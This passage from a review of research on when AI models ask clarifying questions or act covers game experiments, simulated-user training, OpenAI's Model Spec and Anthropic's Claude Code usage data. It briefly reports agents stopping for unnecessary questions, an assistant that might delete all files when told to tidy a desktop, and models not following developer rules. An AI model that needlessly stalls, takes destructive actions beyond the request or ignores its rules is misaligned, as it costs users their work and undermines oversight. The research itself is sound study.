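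In the recorded games, GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time. When the researchers separately asked it to spread its belief over the pieces, it gave the one it had placed an average probability of 0.55. By its own estimate, then, a perfect answer was worth 0.45 times the loss from a wrong piece on an average turn. Unless a question is nearly half as bad as a wrong piece, the ask-or-act rule would have it ask often. When the researchers replayed the instructions to three models, they asked for clarification this often:

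| Model | Pieces shown as images | Pieces described in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

Poelitz and colleagues checked whether the models asked at the right moments by comparing turns on which the AI in the original game had placed the wrong piece with turns on which it had placed the right one. With images, GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where that AI had been wrong and 11% of those where it had been right. With descriptions in words, it asked on 29% and 27%, a difference too small to show that it asked more often when it needed to. The other two models asked too rarely to tell. The comparison is indirect, because the tested models might not have gone wrong on the same turns as the original AI.

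Having a model ask whenever its uncertainty is high would help only a little. The models' stated uncertainty rose sharply as instructions became vaguer, but it barely changed when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. A model often moved most of its probability from the right piece to a lookalike instead of spreading it over the similar pieces. Asking whenever uncertainty was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also interrupted 41% to 48% of the right ones. The value-of-information calculation can't fix this, because it starts from the model's own probabilities.

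Relying on corrections wouldn't have been safe in this game either. In a second study, 210 people read recorded turns from the human partner's point of view and said whether they would accept the AI's move. Each person saw one kind of message:

| What the person saw | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
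| The same, with a warning on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with a warning whenever the AI's stated uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones, partly because the AI often repeated their own vague description. An exact description helped them notice mistakes without the AI asking them anything. Warnings helped further when the researchers, who knew the right answers, chose where to put them. Warnings placed according to the AI's own uncertainty instead reduced acceptance of right moves by 19 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 7, compared with the description alone. The participants judged recordings and couldn't affect the game, so the study doesn't show whether they would have repaired the mistakes they noticed.

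### Learning when to ask, and what

Training might improve both when assistants ask and what they ask. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied timing with a simulated robot that helps simulated people around the house over several days. Each day has 12 hourly steps. At each step, the robot sees part of what the person is doing and guesses what they intend and what help they need. It can ask about either before acting, and it remembers earlier days.

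Robots that could ask questions generally helped more accurately than those that could only guess, especially in the more open-ended tasks. But robots that asked more did not always help more accurately. A language model that decided when to ask after seeing a few examples asked the most and reached high accuracy, while one given no examples also asked often but gained less from it. Two methods that learned when to ask did well with fewer questions, one using reinforcement learning and the other treating asking as a way of deferring to the person.

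He and colleagues measure this trade-off with a single score:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

The formula is simple, but it penalizes questions heavily. A robot that gives the right help half the time without asking scores 0.5. If it asked one question at every step, it would have to be right every time to get the same score. The penalty is also the same whatever is at stake, so the score can't show whether a robot saves its questions for decisions where mistakes would do the most harm. He et al. acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish between kinds of question.

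Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant mainly on what to ask. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, a small model (Qwen3-8B), could then question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

When each assistant could ask one question per missing detail, the trained version recovered 78% of the details and the untrained one 28%. With no questions allowed, both recovered about 14%, so training had improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses. When the trained assistant could decide when to stop, it tended to stop too early and recovered less. One likely reason is that training had fixed the number of questions, so the assistant never practised stopping. A second version, trained with simulated users who might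 lose patience, did no better than the first with impatient users.

The researchers then tested the first trained assistant with 76 people, who each tried to reproduce photographs using an image generator. Participants wrote a request and then answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15 per image. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and the resulting images were closer to the photographs. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers too.

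This is good evidence that practice with simulated users can teach an assistant to ask real people better questions. It doesn't test the choice between asking and acting, because the assistant always asked and the person decided when to stop. The participants also knew what they wanted, because they could look at the photograph throughout, whereas somebody planning a holiday may not know yet.

### What developers ask for and what agents do

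OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, warns that an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files. It tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The first instruction is close to the theory, in which an answer is valuable only if it could change the action. The second doesn't specify how to weigh a possible mistake against the bother of a question. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the Spec's guidelines also tell the assistant to state its assumptions.

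AI models don't always follow the rules their developers write for them. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to test 46 of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's models followed the rules about 76% of the time, as judged by one of OpenAI's own models. That average covers rules on everything from political opinions to the style of refusals, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so it is weak evidence of how today's models handle clarifying questions.

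Data from real use are scarcer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. These were the most common reasons for stopping and interrupting:

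| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
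| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Only some of these stops concern what the user wants. When the agent asks for passwords or test results, it needs access or facts that it lacks, and when it asks for approval, it defers to the user. Some of the corrections may mark places where the agent should have asked first.

Asking more on complex tasks fits the theory if those tasks involve more doubt or more serious mistakes. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Another limitation is that Claude itself sorted the sessions into categories. To show that the questions were worthwhile, Anthropic would need to know how the same tasks would have turned out without them.

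New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to correcting mistakes afterwards, which makes sense if they can spot and undo those mistakes. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

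### Could the answers be wrong?

In theory, the reliability of the user's answers matters as much as the assistant's doubt. Only one of these studies varied it:

| Study | Who answered the questions | Reliability of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Nobody, because each scene ended with the person's choice | Not varied, and the model assumes a perfect answer |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Simulated users | Varied, with unhelpful replies but no false ones |
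| Poelitz and colleagues | Nobody, because the models responded to single recorded turns | Not varied |
| He and colleagues | Simulated people | Not varied in the main experiments |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Simulated users, then 76 people looking at a photograph | Not varied, although the simulated users differed in patience |
| Anthropic | Real users | Not measured |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated user brush off 20% of the assistant's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still scored higher than the other methods when its answer ended the conversation. In further tests with the small Llama model, they raised the share of these replies in steps to 90%. The answers from ordinary reasoning became noticeably worse, but REVOIR's did not.

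A brush-off is a mild failure because it leaves the assistant no worse informed. Suppose our assistant gives "fast" a probability of 0.73 and can ask a free question. If the traveller brushes off 30% of questions and answers the rest correctly, asking raises the chance of buying the right ticket from 0.73 to 0.92. If the traveller instead gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, and the assistant trusts every answer, asking lowers the chance to 0.70.
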